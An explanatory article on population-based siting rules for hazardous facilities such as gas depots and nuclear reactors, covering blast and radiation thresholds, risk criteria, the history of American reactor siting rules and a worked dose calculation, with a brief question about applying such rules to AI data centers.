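# Population-based siting rules for hazardous facilities, and whether they could be applied to AI data centers

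## What is a population-based siting rule?

A siting rule is a legal or administrative test that a location must pass before anyone may build a facility there. Many such tests concern floods, earthquakes or wildlife. Under a population-based siting rule, whether a location passes depends on how far away people live, how many of them there are, or both. Governments apply such rules to nuclear reactors, explosives stores and chemical plants, which in a bad accident can kill people who live well outside the site.

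The rules differ in detail but have the same parts. Take a hypothetical depot that stores liquefied petroleum gas in large tanks. The gas is the hazard. The postulated event, meaning the accident that the rule assumes, is a leak that forms a cloud and explodes. The authority sets a limit on harm, such as a blast too weak to bring down part of a roof. An engineer calculates how far from the tanks the blast weakens to that level, and someone counts the people who live within that distance. The last part is control of the land, because without it new houses can fill that area within a few years.

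Either the operator or a public authority can control the land around a facility. An American reactor operator must have an exclusion area, where it decides all activity and can remove people, according to *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024), a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors. Ireland uses planning permission instead. *Guidance on Technical Land-Use Planning Advice* (2026), a consultation draft from Ireland's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, describes a "consultation distance" around each major chemical site. Within that distance, local planners must seek the regulator's advice before they decide on certain kinds of new building.

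### Measuring harm: overpressure and rem

Limits on harm from explosions are usually expressed as peak overpressure, the amount by which the blast wave raises the air pressure above normal. American sources give it in pounds per square inch (psi); one psi is about 6.9 kilopascals. In the table below, the figures for higher levels of building damage come from *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and the injury thresholds come from the American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*. The lowest levels come from a weaker source, SAFTENG's industrial safety blog post *A lot of folks know that all it takes to break a window is around 0.5 psi*.

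| Peak overpressure | Typical effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 psi | Broken windows | SAFTENG |
| 2 psi | Partial collapse of the walls and roofs of houses | SAFTENG |
| 3 psi | Severe damage to houses; eardrums begin to rupture | *The Effects of Nuclear War*; *MIL-HDBK-1013/14* |
| 5 psi | Destruction of typical houses | *The Effects of Nuclear War* |
| 10 psi | Collapse of most factories and commercial buildings; lung damage begins | *The Effects of Nuclear War*; *MIL-HDBK-1013/14* |
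| 20 psi | Collapse of reinforced concrete structures | *The Effects of Nuclear War* |

A pressure of 5 psi destroys a house but would probably not injure the lungs of a person standing in the open. Falling walls and flying glass therefore endanger people at pressures far below those that kill directly, so a limit meant to protect residents has to be based on damage to their buildings. The table's building figures from 3 psi up describe a one-megaton nuclear explosion. *Structural Damage from Air Blast* points out that a nuclear blast wave lasts longer than one from conventional explosives. It therefore pushes on a building for longer, so the table probably overstates the damage that the same peak pressure from a gas cloud or an ordinary bomb would do.

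The American unit of radiation dose is the rem, which weights the energy the body absorbs by how harmful that kind of radiation is. The international unit is the sievert, which equals 100 rem (National Academies). The NRC's *High Radiation Doses* describes the effects of a single dose. About 25 rem can make men temporarily sterile. At 100 rem a person may have nausea or reddened skin but will likely recover, and at about 500 rem will likely die without medical treatment. The same dose spread over a long period tends to do less harm.

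The American reactor rule uses 25 rem as the dose limit at its boundaries in a rare disaster. For comparison, US Environmental Protection Agency guidance, repeated in a planning document in the MEDBOX online library, allows an emergency worker to receive up to 10 rem to protect valuable property and up to 25 rem to save a life.

### Four families of rule

The simplest rules use a table that lists one fixed distance for each type of facility, such as the minimum number of meters between a gas filling station and the nearest home. The OECD's *Land-use planning*, a chapter of its principles on chemical accidents, calls this the generic approach because it depends on the type of activity and requires no study of the specific site. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that authorities use such tables mostly for small or routine sites,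 and that the distances are often generous. Quantity-distance rules for explosives are a more refined version, in which the required distance depends on the weight stored.

A consequence-based rule sets the distance by the harm that a postulated event would do. For the gas depot, such a rule might forbid homes wherever the worst credible explosion would reach 2 psi. *Land Use Planning Guidelines* (Christou, Struckl and Biermann, 2006), written for the European Commission, gives the reasoning that protection good enough for the worst accident is good enough for every smaller one. The rule is attractive because nobody has to estimate how often tanks explode, but deciding which accidents are "credible" still requires a judgment about likelihood. Experts may exclude an extremely unlikely accident from the analysis, which can greatly reduce the distance.

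A risk-based rule uses the yearly probability of harm at each point. The Irish regulator draws three lines around a chemical site, marking where a person who never left the spot would have a 10, 1 and 0.1 in a million chance per year of being killed by an accident at the site. The regulator accepts fewer kinds of building closer to the site. Christou and colleagues warn that the published failure rates used to calculate such risks are accurate only to an order of magnitude and do not reflect how well an operator runs its plant.

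The density criterion limits the number of residents per square mile, averaged over a circle around the site. For large reactors, the NRC prefers sites where this average is at most 500 for every radius up to 20 miles. The 20-mile circle covers about 1,257 square miles, so it can hold up to about 628,000 people under this criterion. An applicant can run the test with a map and census data, without an accident model.

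A country can combine these families. The American reactor rule sets its inner boundaries by consequence, and the density criterion covers the wider region.

### One plant, four answers

Suppose a hamlet of 200 people lies between 600 and 800 meters from the depot's tanks. A town of 30,000 lies between three and four miles away, and nobody else lives in the area. Engineers expect the worst credible explosion about twice in a million years. It would produce an overpressure of 3 psi at the hamlet's near edge, killing about one in ten people there, and 2 psi at the far edge. The limits in the table are invented too, except for the density criterion, which is the NRC's.

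| Family | Test | This site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Tanks at least 500 m from any home | Nearest home at 600 m | Pass |
| Consequence-based | No home where the explosion would reach 2 psi | 3 psi at the nearest home | Fail |
| Risk-based | No home where the yearly chance of death exceeds 1 in a million | 2 in a million × 1/10 = 0.2 in a million | Pass |
| Density criterion | At most 500 people per square mile over any radius out to 20 miles | 30,200 people within 4 miles (50.3 square miles) = 601 per square mile | Fail |

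The depot fails the two tests for unrelated reasons. It fails the consequence-based test because of the hamlet, and the density criterion because of the town, which the blast could never reach. A density criterion works well only if its radius matches the distance the hazard can reach. A 20-mile radius makes sense for a reactor, whose radioactive release travels on the wind, but makes little sense for a gas tank. With a one-mile radius, the depot would easily meet the density criterion, at 64 people per square mile.

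The passes are also sensitive to errors in the estimated frequency of explosions. If the true frequency is ten times the engineers' estimate, which is within the error that Christou and colleagues describe, the risk at the nearest home rises to 2 in a million and the site fails. The consequence-based result would not change in that case, or if the operator fitted better valves and made the explosion ten times rarer. The usual complaint about consequence-based rules is that they give an operator no credit for making an accident less likely.

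### Individual and societal risk

The risk-based test in the table concerns individual risk, the yearly probability that the facility kills or seriously harms a person at a given place. To find it, an analyst takes each possible accident, multiplies its yearly frequency f by the probability p that it would kill someone at that spot, and adds up the results:

individual risk at a place = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

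Regulators calculate the figure for a place and assume that the person is always there. Otherwise they would have to guess at people's movements, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes are a poor guide to the danger around the plant.

That formula does not include the number of neighbors. If a developer replaced the hamlet with apartment blocks for 5,000 people, all at 600 meters, each resident would still have a risk of 0.2 in a million per year, and the site would still pass. But the explosion that would have killed at most 20 people in the hamlet would now kill about 500.

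Societal risk, the probability of accidents that harm many people at once, covers this gap because it depends on how many people live nearby. Analysts usually plot it as an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, for each value of N. If the authority allows an accident with 100 or more deaths no more than once in 10 million years, the hamlet passes because the explosion would kill far fewer than 100 people there. The apartment blocks fail because the explosion happens about 20 times in 10 million years, or 20 times the limit.

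A site can also fail the individual risk test but pass the societal one. Suppose the only home near the tanks is a farmhouse 300 meters away, where the explosion would kill nine people in ten. The individual risk there is 1.8 in a million, nearly twice the limit. But the farmhouse doesn't affect the societal test, because it houses a family of four and the test concerns accidents with 100 deaths.

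Whether large accidents deserve a separate limit is a matter of values. A planner who cared only about the average number of deaths would treat an accident that kills 500 people once in 500,000 years the same as one that kills one person every thousand years. According to Christou and colleagues, the societal criterion expresses society's aversion to accidents with many victims, and authorities normally apply it in addition to the individual limit.

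### Distance, design and evacuation

Distance is one of three ways to protect the neighbors. The operator can also make the plant safer, or the authorities can plan to evacuate people. At the gas depot, the operator could store less gas so that the 2 psi line fell short of the hamlet, or the county could install sirens and rehearse an evacuation.

To some extent, each can stand in for the others. European law accepts "additional technical measures" at existing chemical plants, which Christou and colleagues define as measures as effective as distance between the plant and the people at risk. Similarly, if the air at a US reactor site would not dilute a release enough by the time it reached the boundary, the NRC requires the designer to add safety features to compensate.

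How well evacuation works depends on how fast the accident unfolds. A fire in an oil tank can burn for hours before the contents boil over, long enough to clear the surrounding streets. An explosion leaves no time for that, so Christou and colleagues want planners to put explosions first when they set distances. They would judge toxic gas clouds, which fall somewhere in between, case by case.

Some distance is worth keeping even when a facility has other protections, because valves can stick and sirens can fail, while distance protects people without anyone having to act. The OECD says land-use planning is no substitute for other safety measures, and the NRC treats remoteness as part of "defense in depth", the practice of using several protections so that people stay safe if any one fails. How much closer to people a safer design should be allowed is still disputed. In July 2026 the NRC's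 *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed lighter siting requirements for reactors whose accidents would do less harm. It keeps the preference for thinly populated areas but would allow denser ones where an assessment of risks and benefits to society justifies it. The agency's chairman hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

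### Accidents and attacks

A 2025 proposal would apply the same idea to the largest AI data centers, building them far from cities so that an attack on one would not kill civilians. A data center has backup fuel and batteries, but nothing on the scale of a reactor's radioactive inventory, so the danger to its neighbors would come mainly from an attack.

It is an open question whether population-based siting rules, which were made for accidents, can serve a facility that is dangerous to live beside mainly because someone might attack it. An engineer can estimate how often gas tanks explode by looking at other gas tanks. That method doesn't carry over easily to attacks, because an enemy can see where a building stands and choose accordingly. The size of the blast would also depend on the weapon, and its location on the attacker's aim. American reactor law gives limited help, because the Code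 of Federal Regulations' *Non-seismic siting criteria* tie the dose limits to postulated accidents and, on security, require only that the site allow adequate security plans and measures.

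## Why did reactor siting begin with distance, and what did containment change?

The planners who chose sites for the first large American reactors relied on distance to protect the plants from attack and the public from accidents. History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes the 1942 search for places to make material for the atomic bomb. To keep the plants out of reach of enemy aircraft, the planners followed a War Department policy of building munitions works between the Appalachians and the Rockies, at least 200 miles from the Canadian and Mexican borders. They also looked for a site away from population centers, and assumed that a plutonium-producing reactor needed two to four miles of empty land around it.

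That empty land made up much of the cost. The planners wanted 200 square miles near Knoxville, Tennessee, at what became Oak Ridge, and buying it meant evicting 400 farm families. Without the reactor, they would have needed only half the land. The colonel in charge did not want to buy the land until he knew the reactor needed that much room. General Leslie Groves, who took over the bomb project that September, went ahead with the purchase at once.

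Then DuPont, the company Groves hired to build and run the plutonium reactor, decided that even this site was too close to Knoxville. Its engineers were new to atomic energy and feared an explosion that would send a lethal cloud over the city. Groves worried more about the region's war factories than about the city, but he agreed to find another site, and the production reactors went to Hanford, in a remote part of Washington State.

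After the war, planners mainly feared Soviet bombers. By 1950 this fear had led officials to search for new plant sites only in the South and the Ohio River region. Moving plants away from Soviet airfields protected the country's plutonium supply but not the people living near the plants, whom accident planning protected.

### The Safeguard Committee's formula

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee to review the hazards of each government reactor. By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the size of the exclusion area, as Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the official history of early nuclear regulation:

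exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

The early government reactors had no containment buildings, so the committee assumed that in the worst accident half of the fission products, the radioactive fragments that build up in the fuel as atoms split, would escape in a cloud. The committee allowed for the weather and the time an evacuation takes, and drew the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body. For gamma rays, that is roughly 300 rem, enough to make someone just outside the boundary seriously ill.

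For a small test reactor with a thermal power of 10 megawatts, or 10,000 kilowatts, the square root is 100 and the radius is one mile. A commercial plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or three million kilowatts. The square root of three million is about 1,732, so the radius is a little over 17 miles.

The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area grows in direct proportion to the power, at about 0.31 square miles per megawatt. The test reactor would need about 3 square miles and the commercial plant about 940, more than four times the land the planners wanted at Oak Ridge. The operator would have to control the whole area. The government could find tracts that large in sparsely populated areas, but a utility wanted its plant as close as possible to its customers because it had to pay for the power lines between them.

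The committee also described a "hazard area" beyond the fence, where people could live but there should be no large or industrially important town. It declined to give a formula for this area because the danger varied by direction with weather, terrain and water. The later American rule kept the same basic arrangement of land the operator controls, then thinly settled land, then towns.

### Steel in place of miles

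General Electric stopped relying on distance alone in the early 1950s, when it enclosed a submarine reactor it was building at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany, in a large steel shell. A research reactor near Chicago soon got a gastight concrete building. Westinghouse then made containment a major feature of the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957 in a fairly densely populated region. Apart from a few remote experiments and some gas-cooled designs, every later American power reactor of the period had a containment structure.

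Rogers McCullough, Mark Mills and the physicist Edward Teller made the case for a tight building in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, presented at a 1955 conference in Geneva. McCullough chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, formed when the safety advisers merged with a panel on reactor locations, and Mills and Teller were members. They argued that a runaway reactor would be nothing like an atomic bomb and that, at worst, pieces of it might fly apart at a few meters per second, as in a car crash.

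A reactor was dangerous to its neighbors because radioactive material could leak out after an accident. A reactor that had produced 250 megawatts of heat for a year would hold enough fission products to contaminate a block of air 1,000 kilometers long, 1,000 kilometers wide and one kilometer high to the limit of tolerance. If the accident itself was fairly mild, a building that survived it could prevent most of the danger by holding the material in.

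Stopping the chain reaction would not remove the need for that building. The fission products go on producing heat, for which McCullough and colleagues gave an approximate formula:

heat after shutdown = 0.07 × normal power × (seconds since shutdown)^–0.2

One second after shutdown, the fuel still gives off 7 percent of its normal heat. After a day it gives off about 0.7 percent, which is more than 20 megawatts for the 3,000-megawatt plant. If the cooling system fails, the fuel can melt and release its contents. The three scientists also warned that hot metal might react with the cooling water and release more energy than the runaway. They added that some reactors would need a building strong enough to serve as a pressure vessel.

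Considering the hazard alone, they preferred a site far from any populous or vital industrial area, and they did not claim that a contained reactor near a city was as safe as one in a desert. They also thought that engineers had a greater duty to the neighbors than to the staff, who had knowingly accepted the risk. But they judged that power reactors had to be near the people who would buy the electricity, so they emphasized safer designs and gastight buildings.

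The AEC took the same view. In February 1956 its general manager, Kenneth Fields, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, that containment would probably replace or supplement isolation. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, a member, asked whether isolation might be wiser. Commissioner Willard Libby replied that reactors, like oil refineries, were never absolutely safe, and that safety had to be balanced against the industry's need to grow. The AEC would accept a site near a dense population if containment would prevent any significant release of radioactive material, and a remote site could make up for weaker containment.

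Libby promised a "reasonable distance" from large cities in every case, but the AEC had no figure for that distance. Within weeks the agency issued construction permits for three contained reactors close to large population centers. One was Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. Its design included a double containment.

### What if the building failed?

All of this depended on the building staying intact. In 1957 an AEC study, WASH-740, estimated the effects of a large accident in which the building failed. For its worst case, the study assumed that half of the fission products escaped, the same share as in the Safeguard Committee's formula, and estimated about 3,400 deaths.

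The study did not stop the AEC from approving contained reactors near towns, but it left regulators to decide which accident a site had to withstand. Mazuzan and Walker explain that planning for the worst conceivable accident would likely have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from populated areas, while trusting the safety equipment completely would have allowed them anywhere. Regulators settled on a "maximum credible accident", the one that would release the most radioactive material after a single equipment failure or operator's mistake. For a water-cooled reactor, they assumed that a large pipe would break, the cooling water would flash into steam and the fuel would melt, but the containment would hold.

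So the regulators assumed that the containment would work in the accident they planned for. They considered even this accident highly unlikely, but admitted they could never be sure they had thought of every accident.

### The withdrawn draft of 1959

Until the late 1950s the AEC judged each site separately. A 1958 case at Elk River, Minnesota, showed the weakness of that method. A rural power cooperative planned a 58-megawatt reactor near a small but growing town. The applicant calculated that a person standing at the exclusion boundary for eight hours after a meltdown would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs radioactive iodine. The safety advisers and the AEC's staff feared that accepting this figure would set the acceptable dose much too high. They still recommended the site, provided that the containment met its specified leak rate and the exclusion area included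 some state-owned land.

The commissioners then asked how the standard at Elk River compared with the one at three sites they had already approved. The safety advisers discussed, among other things, whether it was acceptable for 25 people to receive such a dose, and reached no conclusion.

Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, and Clifford Beck, his chief of hazards evaluation, wanted to publish siting criteria. Some of the advisers favored calculating the total dose to everyone nearby, which would have directly accounted for how many people lived there. Beck objected that this method left out too many variables and would take too long to develop. The draft the AEC published in May 1959 instead suggested an exclusion distance of at least a quarter of a mile, or half to three-quarters of a mile for larger reactors. It also suggested placing plants several miles from the nearest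 town, and larger plants 10 to 20 miles from large cities.

The comments were mostly hostile. An index of the agency's file, the NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0171* (2002), lists letters that June from utilities, reactor builders and at least ten state health departments. It also lists an extension of the comment period to August 24. Speakers attacked the draft at a meeting of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association. An executive of Commonwealth Edison, which was building the Dresden plant in Illinois, called the draft too vague and asked, "Is Dresden a large power reactor?" He said it was large in 1959 but would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. Consolidated Edison of New York found the numbers too rigid and feared that they would soon be out of date.

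Both companies would have had to spend money on a site before knowing how the AEC would read the rule, so the two complaints are less contradictory than they sound. The Forum wanted guidance that the agency could easily change, and the AEC withdrew the draft.

### From rule to guide

Congress soon pressed for another attempt. The AEC had informally turned down a site at Jamestown, New York, for a small reactor, and city officials complained that the agency was applying requirements that had not existed when the talks began. In April 1960 AEC chairman John McCone told the Joint Committee that new criteria were coming. McCullough testified at the same hearings that the safety advisers had held back because they feared written criteria would "acquire a sanctity beyond their value".

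That month a subcommittee of the advisers met to develop site criteria (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Minutes of the Environmental Subcommittee Meeting*, 1960), and Beck's staff wrote their own. The staff's draft, presented in late August, used a dose limit to set the exclusion boundary. A person at the boundary was to receive no more than 25 rem over the whole body in the first two hours of the maximum credible accident. The staff also proposed an "evacuation area" outside the boundary and, in case the containment failed, a minimum distance to the nearest center of more than 25,000 people.

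The safety advisers opposed putting Beck's figures in a regulation, though they did not dispute the figures. They told the commissioners that nobody could prove the numbers by experiment, and that a regulation would give the public an unwarranted impression of certainty. They said it might also discourage work on better limits and make applicants less alert to problems the numbers did not cover. They suggested that Beck publish his method in technical journals instead, where it would count as one informed person's opinion.

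Beck conceded that the numbers were partly arbitrary, but thought them better than undefined procedures that nobody outside the agency could see. He expected applicants to work harder because they would try to "beat the system" by showing that their reactors deserved shorter distances. The advisers' reservations irritated McCone, who wanted to publish something before Congress held hearings on siting.

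Price and Beck made concessions on the rule's form. They turned it into a set of guides, renamed the "evacuation area" the less alarming "low population zone", and removed the phrase "maximum credible accident", but kept the assumed release. The advisers agreed to publication but reserved the right to raise the matter again.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961) included an appendix with a sample calculation and a table of distances for reactors of different power. The table below compares some of those distances, in miles, with the distances given by the 1948 formula.

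| Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion radius, 1948 formula | Exclusion distance, 1961 | Low population zone, 1961 | Population center distance, 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 1,500 | 12.2 | 0.70 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the land the operator had to control shrank from 314 square miles to less than one. Over the same period, the dose limit at the boundary became twelve times stricter, so the rules gave containment more credit than the distances alone suggest. The appendix assumed that the building would leak only 0.1 percent of its air per day.

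Containment did much less to allow reactors near towns. The same reactor's low population zone reached 10 miles, exactly as far as the old exclusion area, and a town of more than 25,000 had to be over 13 miles away. With containment, the operator no longer had to own most of the land, and a limited number of people could live there. But a utility that hoped to build at the edge of a city would have read the appendix as requiring a remote site.

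### Why the distances left the rule

Most of the industry's objections in 1961 concerned that appendix. Utilities and reactor builders told the AEC that exact figures would make flexible guides rigid, and that the example rewarded distance while giving too little credit for better engineering. Bechtel, an engineering firm, argued that design precautions could substitute for greater isolation. The Atomic Industrial Forum's safety committee also worried that the document would encourage opponents to intervene in licensing cases.

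The comments were more mixed than this summary suggests. The AEC's compilation, *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), shows that Pennsylvania Power and Light, which had opposed specific distances in 1959, now found the guides most desirable for a preliminary look at a site. Los Angeles's power department asked for more numbers and fewer words. Northern States Power supported using judgment but warned that some licensed plants might fail the fixed minimums, which could embarrass their owners and the AEC.

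Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another critic, complained that the AEC had set the population center distance without relating it to the dose a population could be allowed to receive. Taken literally, the distance rule would keep the nuclear-powered merchant ship *Savannah* out of New York Harbor. The laboratory also objected to the AEC's stated aim that the number of deaths should not be "catastrophic" even in an accident too unlikely to be credible. Designers could not work to that aim because the AEC had not defined the accident or how many deaths would be catastrophic.

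Consolidated Edison wanted the permitted dose to depend on how many people would receive it, and sent a sample graph. In later regulators' terms, the company was asking for a limit on societal risk. The AEC had already promised to study the total population dose and repeated that promise in 1962, but it did not adopt a limit.

The Forum wrote its own version of the criteria. It removed the sample calculation, and dropped the population center distance because the multiplier behind it, one and one-third times the radius of the low population zone, had no technical basis. The AEC's staff copied whole sections word for word and moved reactor design to the top of the list of factors to consider. They kept the population center distance, on the grounds that it roughly matched how the agency already chose sites.

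The staff still thought a worked example would help applicants, so they took the calculation out of the criteria and published it separately as a technical document, TID-14844. This was close to what the safety advisers had suggested in 1960. The dose limits stayed in the criteria, but the assumptions used to convert them into distances were only technical advice. The text encouraged applicants to argue that other considerations should count at their site. The commissioners approved it on March 23, 1962.

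Mazuzan and Walker compare the distances calculated under the new criteria with those at existing plants. Dresden's exclusion distance was exactly the required 0.5 miles, and Elk River had 0.23 miles where 0.22 was required. Indian Point needed 0.48 miles but had only 0.3, which the regulators excused because of its double containment. The close match is poor evidence that the distances were safe, because the staff had set out to describe the AEC's existing practice. The Indian Point exception does show that by 1962 a utility could use engineering to make up for a site that fell short of the calculated distance, and some utilities soon proposed reactors inside cities.

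Several commenters had also asked what would happen if a town grew toward an approved reactor. The criteria did not address this. The staff believed the distances would keep this from becoming a problem in the near future, and hoped that by the time it did, experience would let them rely more on engineering and less on isolation.

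## How does the American reactor rule turn an accident into distances?

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), approved in March of that year, took effect in May as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant assumes that the core melts, works out how much radioactive material leaks from the building, and calculates the dose to a person downwind. The boundaries go where that dose falls to the limit.

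The procedure still applies to older plants under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, which sets three distances. The exclusion area must be large enough that a person standing on its boundary for the first two hours after the release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and no more than 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

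Residents of the low population zone must be few enough and spread out enough that the authorities have a reasonable chance of protecting them in a serious accident. The same two dose limits apply to a person who stays at the zone's outer boundary until the radioactive cloud has passed.

The population center distance is the distance from the reactor to the nearest edge of a center of more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and one-third times the radius of the low population zone. The applicant must draw the center's edge according to where people live, regardless of city limits. A very large city may have to be farther away.

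The rule sets no numerical limit on how many people may live in the low population zone. A draft from August 1960 had capped the number at 10,000, with no more than 2,000 in any one-eighth of the circle, according to *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019). John Parillo, an NRC engineer, petitioned his own agency as a private individual to change the dose limits.

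### From the melted core to the outside air

The AEC's worked example, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (Technical Information Document 14844; DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), supplied the assumptions that American plants used for decades. It considers a pressurized water reactor whose cooling water escapes through a broken pipe.

The next step is to set the source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that escapes. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that the core releases all of its noble gases, half of its halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1 percent of its solids into the building. Together these are about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity. Half of the released iodine then sticks to walls and equipment, so a quarter of the core's iodine stays in the air and can leak out.

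The calculation assumes that the building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents per day for the whole period over which doses are calculated. A real leak would slow as steam condensed and the pressure fell, and "Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites" estimates that ignoring this might make the doses five to ten times too high.

The calculation assumes that a temperature inversion, with warm air lying over cooler air, keeps the cloud from spreading upward, and that the wind blows at one meter per second straight toward the person without changing direction. Such still air occurs 15 to 25 percent of the time in most of the United States. The calculation also does not count on water sprays or air filters inside the building, although many plants would have them.

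### The dose formula

For large reactors the critical dose is the one to the thyroid from inhaled iodine. The document calculates it in two steps, which combine into one formula:

thyroid dose = K × (Q × P × R) / (π × u × σy × σz)

The values below cover the first two hours and are for iodine-131, the longest-lived of the five iodine isotopes in the calculation. A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.

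| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Thyroid dose for each curie inhaled | 1.48 million rem |
| Q | Iodine that leaks out during the exposure, for each megawatt of thermal power | 0.52 curies |
| P | Thermal power of the reactor | 1,000 megawatts in this example |
| R | Breathing rate | 0.000347 cubic meters per second |
| u | Wind speed | 1 meter per second |
| σy, σz | Spread of the cloud sideways and upward, in meters | σy × σz = 0.014 × d^1.5, where d is the distance in meters |

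Q × P is the total amount of iodine-131 that leaks out. Dividing it by the wind speed and the size of the cloud gives the amount that drifts past the person's face. R is the share they inhale, and K converts that amount into a dose.

Q follows from the assumptions above. The core holds about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, and a quarter of that, 6,275 curies, stays airborne. At a leak rate of 0.1 percent per day, one part in 12,000 of the airborne iodine escapes in two hours, or 0.52 curies per megawatt.

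At one kilometer, σy × σz is 0.014 × 31,600, or about 443 square meters. The 1,000-megawatt reactor leaks 520 curies, of which the person inhales

520 × 0.000347 / (3.14 × 1 × 443) = 0.00013 curies

and that gives the thyroid about 192 rem. The other four iodine isotopes bring the total to 355 rem, which is over the limit. Because the dose falls with the distance to the power 1.5, it reaches 300 rem at 1.12 kilometers, or 0.70 miles. The exclusion area must extend that far.

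A person at the edge of the low population zone breathes the cloud until the iodine has decayed. Over that time the building leaks 72 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt instead of 0.52. The document assumes slower breathing, to allow for rest and sleep, but the thyroid dose is still 612 rem at 10 kilometers and falls to 300 rem at about 16 kilometers, or 10 miles. Adding a third to that distance gives a population center distance of 13.3 miles.

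DiNunno and colleagues printed slightly different distances, probably because they read them off a graph:

| Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion distance (miles) | Low population zone (miles) | Population center distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

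The longest distances are the least certain. A newer method of predicting how clouds spread agreed with this one out to about seven miles but gave somewhat higher concentrations beyond that.

Where the iodine dose limit sets the distance, doubling the reactor's power increases it by about 59 percent. Below about 300 megawatts, the exclusion distance changes much more slowly with power because the whole-body dose limit sets it instead. Many early containment buildings were steel shells about an inch thick, which did little to stop gamma rays from the material trapped inside. A person at the fence of a small plant would therefore have reached the whole-body limit of 25 rem from these rays before reaching the limit of 300 rem from iodine.

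The document compares 15 built or proposed reactors with the method's results, and five fell short on at least one distance. A 48-megawatt reactor at Piqua, Ohio, had an exclusion distance of 0.14 miles, but the method required 0.21. A Pacific Gas and Electric reactor was three miles from a population center, less than the calculated 4.6.

### What sprays and filters did to the distances

Reactors soon became larger than those in the table. For a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) commercial plant, the formula gives an exclusion distance of about 1.5 miles, a low population zone of 21 miles and a population center distance of 28 miles. Few sites near a utility's customers could have met those distances.

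Applicants could avoid these distances because the rule told them to use the leak rate they could demonstrate and the weather at their own site. They could also claim credit for sprays and filters that remove iodine from the building's air. DiNunno and colleagues estimated that such equipment could cut the iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000.

If sprays cut the iodine dose to a tenth, the low end of that range, each distance shrinks by a factor of 4.6. The 3,000-megawatt plant then needs an exclusion distance of 0.3 miles, a low population zone of 4.5 miles and a population center distance of 6 miles. With much more credit for the sprays, iodine stops being the main concern, and the applicant has to check the whole-body dose instead.

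A modest amount of engineering could make up for a short exclusion distance. Regulators had accepted a short distance at Indian Point, a plant near New York City, because it had double containment. At the plant's actual boundary of 0.30 miles, the formula gives a thyroid dose a little over 600 rem, about twice the limit, so the second containment had to cut the iodine leak by only about half.

The calculation for Zion, a much larger plant on Lake Michigan north of Chicago, relied on sprays. NRC staff recalculated the plant's accident doses in 1998 with a newer source term, and Parillo reproduces the results. With sprays and a leak rate of 0.1 percent per day, the thyroid dose was 145 rem at the exclusion boundary, within the 300 rem limit, and 48 rem at the edge of the low population zone. When the staff raised the leak rate to 1 percent per day, the dose at the exclusion boundary rose to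 1,398 rem, more than four times the limit.

By the late 1970s, some NRC staff worried that sprays, filters and double containments could make almost any site acceptable on paper. The population center distance was the most vulnerable to this, because it was meant to protect towns if the containment failed. Robert Loewenstein, the acting head of the AEC's licensing division, told Congress in 1961 that the distance would prevent lethal exposures in the nearest center even if that happened. But a year earlier, Beck had described a basis for the distance under which a sudden uncontained release would give people at the city's edge a dose lethal to half of them.

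Yet the rule derives this distance from the low population zone, whose radius assumes that the containment holds. In the example above, sprays allow the edge of the town to be 6 miles away instead of 28. If the containment building failed, the sprays might not work, and the cloud would reach the town far less diluted than the original calculation provided for.

### What 25 rem means

The 25 rem figure came from advice about radiation workers. A 1959 federal handbook said that a worker who received this dose once in a lifetime, in an accident or emergency, could leave it out of their exposure record. A footnote in Part 100 cites this advice, but says that 25 rem and 300 rem to the thyroid are reference values for judging a site against a very unlikely accident, not acceptable emergency doses for the public.

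Trainers at several power plants missed the distinction and taught workers that emergency doses did not count toward their records, until the NRC corrected them in 1984.

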